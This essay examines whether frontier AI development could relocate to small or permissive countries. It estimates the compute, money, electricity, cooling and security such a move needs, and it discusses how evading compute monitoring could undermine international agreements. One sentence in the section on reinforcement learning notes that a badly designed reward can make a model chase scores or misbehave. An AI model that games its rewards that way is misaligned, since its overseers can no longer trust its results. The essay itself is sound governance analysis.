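# Could frontier AI development move to a small or permissive country?

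## What does moving frontier AI development abroad involve?

Frontier AI development means building AI models at or near the highest current capability, including the experiments and every stage of training. It needs advanced chips, large amounts of electricity, capital and skilled researchers, and a few countries, above all the United States and China, hold most of these. Several governments have passed or are considering rules for this work. An AI haven is a jurisdiction that, by choice or through weak enforcement, hosts AI work that other states restrict. The term comes from "tax haven" and reflects a similar suspicion that a company facing a strict rule at home may continue the work elsewhere.

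### How developers make a frontier model

Developers start by collecting text, images and code from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful material, and putting the rest into a form that a model can learn from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this work can take a great deal of human labour, much of it spent on labelling examples. Developers can easily move the finished dataset abroad because it is a collection of files.

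Experiments come next and continue throughout. A company tests ideas in small training runs, uses existing models to write synthetic data (artificial training material), and trains some models that it never releases. Together, this work takes more computing than the final training run, which produces the named model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% for Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their totals. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

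A company that wants to move and stay at the frontier therefore has to bring its whole laboratory, not just enough capacity for one big training run. A follower may need less. Denain and Wu point out that a company can skip much of the trial and error by learning from the leaders what works, though their three cases don't settle how much this saves, since MiniMax fits the idea but Z.ai doesn't.

Pretraining is the first stage of training itself. The model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network, until it predicts such data well. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers usually put these chips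 together in large data centres because communication between distant machines slows training.

Post-training turns the resulting base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates post-training as needing a lot of labour and a moderate amount of computing. It also attributes a growing part of recent progress to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, so a rule that covered only pretraining would miss much of that progress.

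Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions. One answer costs little, but the cost adds up across millions of users, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need more computing for each question. Developers also run models for their own research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that the company estimates less than a third of it went to serving customers.

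### FLOP, H100-equivalents and IT power

Engineers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in the number format most common for training. Training runs reach only part of that peak; Denain and Wu assume between 15% and 35% for pretraining on a close variant of the chip. At a third of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 about 9,600 years, or 40,000 of them about three months.

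Companies own many kinds of accelerator, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip with twice the computing capacity of an H100 counts as two. For electricity, the useful figure is IT power, the power drawn by the computing equipment alone. A site also needs power for cooling and other overheads. If these add a fifth, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power needs 120 megawatts of supply.

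### Why rules aim at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why governments that want to steer AI have looked to computing power, or "compute". The paper lists three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute), along with the people who combine them. Anyone with a dataset, an algorithm or a model's trained weights can share a copy and keep the original. By contrast, thousands of chips in one place draw enough electricity for outsiders to notice, a seller or cloud company can refuse a customer, officials can count chips and calculations, and very few firms can design and make chips.

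The idea became part of American policy in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had exceeded that threshold when Sastry and colleagues wrote a few months later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people still use the number as a reference point.

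Sastry and colleagues also listed what might weaken the method over time, including better algorithms, better hardware and the incentive to evade. Better algorithms now look like the most pressing of these. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since trailing clusters that nobody monitors may soon be enough for frontier training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. The figure also covers only the training of each model, and the experiments behind it presumably took a good deal of additional compute.

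The inputs that can be copied are the easier ones for a haven to obtain, so any argument that a haven couldn't support frontier AI development has to rest mainly on the difficulty of obtaining chips and people who know how to use them.

### Four ways to move

"Moving AI abroad" can mean at least four things, and they require very different inputs to cross a border.

| Move | What must enter the host country | What may stay outside |
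|---|---|---|
| An existing company relocates | Senior staff, code, data, weights and money; accelerators too, unless the host already has enough | Users, and any foreign data centres still open to the company |
| The host state builds its own developer | Accelerators, and usually researchers with frontier experience | Foreign developers and their trade secrets |
| A foreign company rents computing in the host | Accelerators, plus the company's code and data over a network | The company itself and nearly all its researchers |
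| Someone copies trained weights there | A set of files, and enough accelerators to run them | Everything that went into training |

Relocating a company is the most demanding way to move frontier AI development abroad. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* deals with a company that tries to leave against its government's wishes. American cloud providers, banks, shipping firms and advisers would face legal consequences for helping, so the company would have to move its data, chips and other assets largely alone. If it left the chips behind, it would probably lose its competitive position, unless it was already extremely far ahead.

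A state that builds its own AI developer usually calls this sovereign AI. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines the term as the ability to govern strategically important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, with enough autonomy over data, compute, model adaptation and safety controls. A government can want this for reasons unrelated to other countries' rules, and the country is a haven only if it hosts work that other countries restrict.

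Companies already rent data centres abroad on a large scale. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that training suits this arrangement well because, unlike a service that answers questions in real time, a training run doesn't need to be near users. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier data centres there. But both tenant and landlord remain subject to the laws of their home countries. International law lets a state regulate conduct on its territory, as well as the conduct of its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act.

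Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often the second principle could matter in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They compiled data up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects by number and 48% by investment value. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, and public information on China is thin. Even so, a good part of the computing abroad has an American operator, which Washington can instruct.

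*Beyond Training* (2026) uses a scheme from Hawkins and colleagues that separates three levels of sovereignty over compute: the country where the data centre stands, the home country of the company that operates it, and the home country of the company that sells the AI chips. A permissive host controls the first. If an American firm runs the site on Nvidia chips, the United States has leverage over both the operator and the chip vendor.

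Copying a model's weights, its trained parameters, is by far the smallest move. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without permission, while copying a closed model requires theft or a willing insider. The host gets the model's existing capabilities and can post-train it further, but doesn't get the means to build the next one.

### Would a restriction only displace the work?

If one jurisdiction can host work that others restrict, the restrictions may do little more than move the work. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write in *AI regulation* that a company can respond to regulation by complying, leaving the market or evading the rules. By evasion they mean moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original one. Their example is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the fair-use doctrine protected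 it, and so avoided European copyright liability for the scanning while European readers could still use the service.

The host country has a reason to cooperate because it gets part of the gains. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation and left other EU countries to bear costs. The regulating government can respond by applying its law abroad. The United States did so in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant even when it is stored in another country.

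In this model, evasion is easy for intangible goods that cost almost nothing to copy, and hard for a business that relies on large physical assets a state can seize. Frontier AI has features of both, because its product is a file but making it requires a building full of scarce chips that uses at least as much electricity as a town.

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, expected the intangible side of AI development to matter more than the physical side. Nussbaum compared AI with offshore finance, where chains of companies in different jurisdictions shield owners from tax and law, and with merchant ships, many of which fly the flag of Panama or Liberia to escape stricter rules. Nussbaum argued that digital systems should be even harder to tie to one jurisdiction than ships, which are large and easy to track. The ship comparison seems weaker for frontier training, because a shipowner can change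 the flag and keep the same ship and offices, while a developer that wants a different territorial law over its data centre needs a data centre in that territory. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare even among digital firms, partly because firms expect governments to retaliate.

Whether a company would move abroad depends largely on how much a rule restricts it. Few would move to avoid paperwork, but limits on development itself could be a stronger reason, and people inside the industry now propose them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to a call by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for coordination on the pace of frontier development. Kaplan discusses a plan from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, under which each laboratory would stop at common limits, based partly on how well its pretrained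 models predict text, until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead restrict the share of computing used to make models more capable, which drops from 66% to 20% in their illustration. If a laboratory in a permissive country ignored such limits, it could overtake those that followed them, and fear of this might be enough to stop the others from agreeing to the limits.

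Such a laboratory would have to be at the frontier, though, and people who warn of havens don't always say whether they mean frontier capability or the capability the frontier had a year ago. Reaching the frontier is much harder than matching where it was a year ago. The research organisation Epoch AI expects any capability that appears at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If so, last year's capability will reach many countries whether or not any of them tries to be a haven. This would do little to weaken a rule about the pace of development, but it could greatly weaken a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of circulation.

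The size of the host country matters too. If the United States or China declined to regulate, it would already have its own developers, researchers and capital, and other states would have to deal with it through great-power diplomacy. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation in such diplomacy, with occasional bursts of cooperation. A small state would have to bring in most of what it needs from countries that may object.

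A small host would need enough advanced chips, continued access to newer ones, and the electricity to run and cool them. It would also need funding. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Researchers would have to be willing to move there, and the frontier would keep advancing while the facilities were being built. Other governments might also notice the project in time to act. Brookings describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, and in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three that belonged to Amazon's cloud business in the Middle East.

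## How much computing and money does a frontier model take?

Training a frontier model takes less computing than most outsiders believed until December 2026. Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP for their whole training. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, clarified on social media that the count includes post-training, as backslashN pointed out, and that many of the models took considerably less.

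The word "most" allows exceptions, and the statement covers only released models. Anthropic also has three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, scored 179.4. The November model may well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, which would not contradict anything Anthropic wrote.

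Kaplan also predicted that even a developer that did not limit the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, because better algorithms have lately improved capability more than additional training compute has. Such a developer would still need a great deal of other compute, mainly for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has an interest in this argument. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. This gives Anthropic a motive to publicise a low number, but it is only a weak reason to doubt that number.

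Outside estimates had been higher. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, runs would reach a little over 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. On 30 November, four days before Anthropic published its figure, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated the leading models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

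Vladimir Nesov had thought that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, but in the reply to backslashN says 25,000 is more likely. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed until January 2027, will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These are one commentator's inferences from prices and hardware, and the disclosure had just shown an earlier set to be too high. Still, 10^26 FLOP seems a reasonable estimate for a current frontier release, and 10^27 a reasonable allowance for the largest models and the next generation.

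### One training run, step by step

Completing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, each chip delivers about 396 trillion FLOP per second, or 3.08 × 10^21 FLOP over the 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the power draw of an H100 as 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's processors, memory and networking. Other IT equipment in the building adds about 14%, which brings the total to 1,453 watts per chip, or 47 megawatts for all the chips. Epoch AI allows another 20% to 40% for overheads, so the grid or a private plant would have to supply between 57 and 66 megawatts.

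Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking make up $26 billion of this, and the building, land and utility works make up the other $12 billion. At that rate, a 47-megawatt site costs about $1.8 billion.

A developer buying chips in 2026 would probably choose something newer than the H100. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems can do as much computation as 2.53 H100s and needs 2,090 watts of IT power, so the same run fits into a smaller site. The table shows the requirements with each type of chip, both for this run and for one ten times as large.

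| Training run (90 days, 40% of peak speed) | Chips | IT power | Capital cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP on H100s | 32,500 | 47 MW | $1.8 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP on GB200s | 12,800 | 27 MW | $1.0 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP on H100s | 325,000 | 470 MW | $18 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP on GB200s | 128,000 | 270 MW | $10 billion |

These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. The 40% figure is generous by Denain and Wu's standards. At 15%, the bottom of their range, the smaller run would need about 87,000 H100s and a site costing $4.8 billion. But an H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use, and that could halve the requirement. A developer willing to take six months could halve it again. Epoch also applies one price per watt to every kind of chip, so the costs in the H100 rows may be far off for anyone buying used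 hardware. I would not be surprised by any cost between half a billion and five billion dollars.

Either way, the hardware is not unusual by 2026 standards. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s in 2024 and had a single cluster of 100,000 by the end of that year. A third of that cluster could complete the 10^26 run.

Renting lowers the entry price much further. The run takes about 70 million H100-hours. Epoch AI cites long-term contract prices of about $1.30 an hour from August 2025. At that rate the run would cost $91 million, and at $2 an hour it would cost $140 million. The 10^27 run would cost roughly $1 billion. Buying costs far more because the buyer can keep using the site for years after the run.

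### Why companies build gigawatt sites anyway

A final training run can be done with 47 megawatts, but companies build sites twenty times as large because such runs are a small part of what a frontier developer does with its chips.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million and Meta's Superintelligence Labs about 1 million. The uncertainty is large (Anthropic's figure could be anywhere from 840,000 to 1.7 million) but hardly affects the comparison, because 32,500 H100s would be less than 3% of Anthropic's central estimate. OpenAI's capacity came to 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years before. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a newcomer would have to spend about $72 billion to match OpenAI, or $53 billion to match Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts.

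Companies rarely publish how they divide this computing, so the best figures come from leaks and filings. Epoch AI concludes from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60 to 40. It derives the inference figure from the company's reported gross margin, so that figure may include some other costs of serving customers. OpenAI divided its computing about equally between the two that year, spending around $8 billion on research and development. Anthropic estimates that under a third of its computing went to serving customers in the first half of 2026, which suggests that research took a growing share even as sales rose sharply.

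Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. At a company that uses half its computing for research, the same share would mean that final runs take about 5% of the total. The share may be even smaller at Anthropic. Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, while ten runs of 10^26 FLOP would cost between $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion at the rental prices above.

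Most of the rest of the research budget goes on finding out what works. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, treats progress in AI software as the product of two inputs that depend on each other: people (or AI agents) who think of ideas, and chips that test them. In one version, which Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt, progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

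The formula gives a rough idea of how fast a small host could progress. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had something like 700,000 H100-equivalents for research. A haven with 32,500 H100s would have about 4.6% of that, and 0.046 to the power of 0.45 is about 0.25. With the same researchers and every chip used for experiments, the haven would progress about a quarter as fast as Anthropic. This figure is only an illustration, because the exponents are a modelling assumption and applying them to a twentyfold gap is a large extrapolation. It also ignores what a follower can learn from the leaders.

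Reinforcement learning has added to the demand for compute. 机器之心 reports the figures Kaplan used to show its effect. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretraining loss and scored only 137. Large gains can evidently come after pretraining. To get them, Anthropic maintains thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. A badly designed reward can make a model chase scores or misbehave. The 10^26 figure includes the compute for a released model's own reinforcement learning, but presumably not the trials that went into designing the environments.

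Generating synthetic training data also takes chips, because it requires inference. Inference for customers takes chips away from research, but the revenue helps pay for the next round of chips.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the IT power of the world's largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (growth of about 2.3 times a year), while its computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3 times a year). Computing has grown faster than power because chips have improved. If these trends continued, a host that matched the largest site on opening day and then stopped buying chips would have about 9% of the largest site's computing capacity two years later.

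### Who pays for it

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to You, and its spending has roughly quadrupled each year since. No start-up could pay for that with its own money. In November 2025 the company announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how outside funding made this possible.

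Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion in debt to finance chips for Anthropic. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money in stages, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from the sale of the systems, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that lacks Broadcom's support and ranks behind the rest for repayment.

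The buildings have a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, a firm called Fluidstack rents the sites for Anthropic's use, and Google guarantees part of the rent. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing, but there are some signs of strain. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking had reached 1.4% of American GDP at the start of the year, twice its earlier share.

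A small country would have to spend a much larger share of its output. One gigawatt costs $38 billion, which is more than Iceland produces in a year (roughly $33 billion in 2024) and about one and a half times Malta's annual output. If Iceland invested the same 1.4% of GDP as the United States, it would take nearly four years to pay for the 47-megawatt site. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with economies of around $550 billion each, would need about 7% of a year's output for a gigawatt. The big sovereign wealth funds could manage the sum, which is about 2% of the $1.7 trillion that Norway's fund held at the end of 2024 and 11% to 12% of the roughly $330 billion held by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund.

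A poorer host could look for foreign lenders, but Anthropic's financing would be hard to copy in a country that was sheltering a company from American rules. Broadcom and Google are American companies, so they would take a legal risk by guaranteeing such a project. The racks would also be worse collateral if nobody could lawfully export and resell them. A rich state could use its own treasury instead of relying on outside guarantors, but only a handful of potential hosts could afford to do so, mostly oil and gas exporters and financial centres.

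A single training run is therefore cheap compared with a continuing programme. Dozens of governments could afford $2 billion for a site, and many private companies could afford $100 million to rent one for three months, if someone would sell or rent them the chips. Programmes that produce a new frontier model every few months are much rarer, because they cost tens of billions of dollars to set up, their computing has to multiply every year, and they need researchers who know which experiments to run.

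That scarcity depends on the leaders keeping their results secret. Under Plan A, a proposal that backslashN gives as an example of the agreements at risk, developers would publish their advances in training algorithms while inspectors monitored every cluster large enough to use them. If 32,500 old chips are enough, a haven that evaded the inspectors could use the published advances and skip most of the research programme.

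## Which small countries have the electricity, cooling and sites?

Almost any country with a stable grid could power one frontier-sized training run, but few small countries could power a site as large as those the leading companies use. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on GB200s needs about 27 megawatts (MW) for computing. Epoch AI finds that cooling and other overheads add about 30% to the IT power of the 99 AI data centres it tracks, so a 50 MW supply would be enough, leaving about 38 MW for computing. A gigawatt supply would leave about 770 MW, making the site the fourth largest on Epoch AI's list. The largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 MW of IT power.

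A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and one of 50 MW uses 0.44 TWh. The table compares both with the yearly electricity of seven countries.

| Country | Electricity per year | Share for 1 GW | Share for 50 MW | Surplus or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 173 TWh (demand, 2025) | 5% | 0.3% | Needs new plants for its planned 5 GW campus |
| Norway | 162 TWh (2025) | 5% | 0.3% | Net exports of 21 TWh, but long queues for the grid |
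| Singapore | 60 TWh (2024) | 15% | 0.7% | Plans to import up to 6 GW by 2035 |
| New Zealand | 44 TWh (2025) | 20% | 1% | Tight in dry years |
| Ireland | 29–46 TWh (supply, 2025) | 19–31% | 1–1.5% | Relies on gas when the wind drops |
| Iceland | about 20 TWh | 44% | 2% | Shortage forecast until 2029 |
| Albania | 7.5 TWh (2025) | 117% | 6% | Net imports of 0.9 TWh |

Most of these totals are official. Statistics Norway and New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, publish generation for 2025, and EMA's *Energy Balance* covers Singapore. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (2026) gives average hourly supply, which ranges from 3.26 gigawatt-hours on June nights to 5.26 on November evenings, so the year's total is between 29 and 46 TWh. Iceland's figure comes from Blöchliger's OECD study, *Powering the electricity sector in the face of climate change*, and Albania's comes from its statistical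 institute, as reported by the trade site Serbia Energy. The UAE's figure is the weakest because it comes from IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a paid press item that cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

Paraguay may have the best surplus of any small country outside the table. It owns half of the 14 GW Itaipú dam and sells the unused part of its share to Brazil, though rising demand at home is shrinking that surplus. Bhutan exports hydropower to India in summer but has to buy power back in winter, when its rivers run low. Qatar has more gas than it can use at home. Luxembourg imports most of its electricity, so a large data centre there would depend on its neighbours' power stations.

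### From a national total to a working supply

A data centre needs power at every hour, and yearly totals don't show the days when supply is low. Renewables supplied 86% of Ireland's grid electricity on the best day of 2025 and 11% on the worst, mainly because the wind varied. Hydropower is steadier from day to day but depends on the year's rain and snow. Iceland's national power company started 2025 in difficulty after a long drought, although it met all its commitments and its reservoirs had recovered by December (Landsvirkjun, 2026). A country could normally import power from a neighbour in such a year, but Iceland's grid has no link to any other country (Landsnet, 2026).

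Training can survive interruptions better than most industrial processes. Developers regularly save a copy of the model, and after a power cut they restart from the latest one. The main loss is the time the hardware sits idle. Servers and networking cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so if they last five years, a day without electricity wastes about $14 million at a one-gigawatt site and about half a million dollars at a 38 MW site. A haven could therefore accept a cheap electricity contract that lets the grid operator cut it off for a few weeks a year. A cloud company could hardly do that to its paying customers.

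Power also has to reach the site. Norway has a large surplus (net exports of 20.75 TWh in 2025, according to Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025*), enough in principle for two one-gigawatt sites. Much of it is in the north, where monthly spot prices stayed between 2 and 10 øre per kilowatt-hour (about 0.2 to 1 US cent) from January to October because the lines south could not carry more. But the Norwegian Government's *A data centre industry for a greener future* counted 2,691 MW of grid capacity already reserved for new data centres and another 4,390 MW in the queue. Argus Media has since put the figures at 3.5 GW and 5.4 GW. Data centres use about 2% of the country's electricity but hold 40% of all reserved capacity, according to Teknologirådet, a public body that advises on technology. The grid operator, Statnett, has now halted new reservations for data centres, the trade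 site Datacenter Forum reports.

A 50 MW connection is still possible in Norway. Datacenter Forum (2026) reported that in March 2026 Statnett assigned 50 MW to an existing industrial building in Mo i Rana, in the north of the country. The owner, the solar and battery manufacturer T1 Energy, was still queuing for another 396 MW. Norway's government might also be able to move a data centre up the queue if it badly wanted it. The law firm CMS explains that since July 2026 the government can order grid companies to connect a given customer first if national security requires it.

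It is harder for a small grid to provide reserve, the spare generation that operators keep ready in case a power station fails. Singapore's regulator, EMA, sets the minimum reserve margin at 27%. Operators also have to keep the grid running if a large customer suddenly disconnects. Iceland's grid carries about 2.3 GW on average. If a gigawatt data centre tripped off it, the generators would have far more power than the remaining users could take, and would speed up until protective equipment shut some of them down. Training also causes smaller swings in demand throughout the day, because thousands of chips start and pause together. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts when it trained Llama 3. Batteries can smooth these swings, but they add to the cost.

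A developer can avoid much of this by building its own power station. Brookings describes on-site generation as one of the more promising ways around slow grids, although such projects compete for gas and for turbines with long waiting times. One or two trailer-mounted turbines could supply 50 MW. Generating a gigawatt at 50% efficiency would take about 1.7 billion cubic metres of gas a year, roughly 1% of Qatar's production. A country without gas would need a shipload of liquefied gas about every three weeks, and anyone trying to stop the project could pressure the sellers, shipowners and insurers.

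### Heat and water

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which operators must move away from the chip and release outdoors.

The older method for the first step is to blow cool air over metal fins attached to the chips. Air no longer suits the densest machines, such as Nvidia's GB300 system, which holds 72 chips in one cabinet and draws about 140 kilowatts, according to an estimate cited by IT Business Net. Newer sites pump liquid through metal plates that sit directly on the chips, since liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air. The liquid runs in a closed loop, so the loop itself uses up hardly any water. Borealis, an Icelandic operator, is preparing its Blönduós campus for this kind of cooling, according to Datacenter Forum (2026).

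Fans can cool the loop without evaporating water if the outdoor air is cold enough. In hot weather the operator has to add chillers, which are large refrigeration machines that use a lot of electricity, or let water evaporate in cooling towers. Evaporation uses much less electricity but works poorly in humid air, such as in Singapore or on the Gulf coast in summer.

Heat and water scarcity cost little compared with the chips. New data centres in the UAE aim to use about 18% more electricity over the year than their IT equipment needs, according to IT Business Net. If a Nordic site cut that overhead to 10%, it would save 80 MW for each gigawatt of IT power, or about $28 million a year at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each litre of evaporated water removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a gigawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would use 13 million cubic metres a year. Desalinating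 that much seawater takes around 46 gigawatt-hours, half a percent of the site's own electricity. At a dollar per cubic metre, the water would cost $13 million a year. These sums are small next to the $38 billion cost of a site, but a poor landlocked country without a large river could not solve a water shortage so easily.

Peak electricity demand is a bigger problem in the Gulf than the yearly electricity bill. A data centre's chillers work hardest on August afternoons and nights, when air conditioning use is also highest, and the grid has to supply both.

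Very few countries have too little land. The original plan for the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi covered 26 square kilometres, or about 5 per gigawatt. At that density, one gigawatt would take up 0.7% of Singapore's territory, although taller buildings would reduce this. Operators have already gone across the strait to Malaysia, and Epoch AI lists two sites in Johor.

### Distance from users

Training can be far from users because almost all the communication happens inside the site, where the chips exchange results at least every few seconds over very fast local links. The site mainly needs to receive the training data and later send out the finished weights.

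An ordinary commercial internet line can carry training data in and model weights out. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), about what Meta used for Llama 3, is roughly 60 terabytes of text. A 10-gigabit line could deliver it in 13 hours, and could send out the weights of a trillion-parameter model, about 2 terabytes, in under half an hour. Video is much bulkier, and ten petabytes of it would take nine days over a 100-gigabit line, though a company could also fly the data in on drives.

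Distance matters more for inference. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between New York and Abu Dhabi takes at least 110 milliseconds, and one between New York and Reykjavik about 42. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice either delay. A voice conversation or a robot's control system may suffer, and an agent that makes 500 calls, one after another, to files on another continent loses most of a minute. These delays don't affect inference for research, so a remote host could do nearly all of a laboratory's computing except some services to customers.

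The site still needs at least two independent internet routes out of the country. Iceland has three submarine cables to Europe. Bhutan and Paraguay are landlocked and must route their traffic through neighbours, and a neighbour that objected could make it hard for a foreign company's remote staff to work. However, a training run with its data already on site could continue without a connection.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

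The Gulf states have energy, money and space, but their data centres are exposed to military attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE cloud region went offline. According to the Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, this was the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain*).

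Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the American military. The Free Press Journal reports that more than 109 cloud services in the UAE region failed or slowed down after the first attack, and that the Guards hit an Amazon building in Bahrain again later that month. Six months later, the Bahrain region was still effectively offline and Amazon had given up on recovering data held only in one of the UAE zones, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Most customers had used backups to move elsewhere, and Amazon was still replacing the damaged equipment.

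A developer that kept copies of its code and weights abroad could recover from losing data too. Losing the chips would be worse, especially for a host that could not legally order new ones.

The UAE still plans to build its 5 GW AI campus, but may change the design after Iranian threats. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened the campus's first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, in a video that showed its location on a map. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Some of the six people familiar with the project cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, expect the rest of the campus to become a network of sites across the country, with air defences and perhaps some underground halls. The first phase would continue with added protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going ahead as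 planned. Reuters could not find out how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project.

Brookings doubts that hardened buildings and air defences would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones, or protect the power supply around a site. The UAE also relies heavily on American interceptors. It could count on these as a partner of the United States, but perhaps not if it sheltered companies fleeing American law.

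### Moratoria at home, one huge customer abroad

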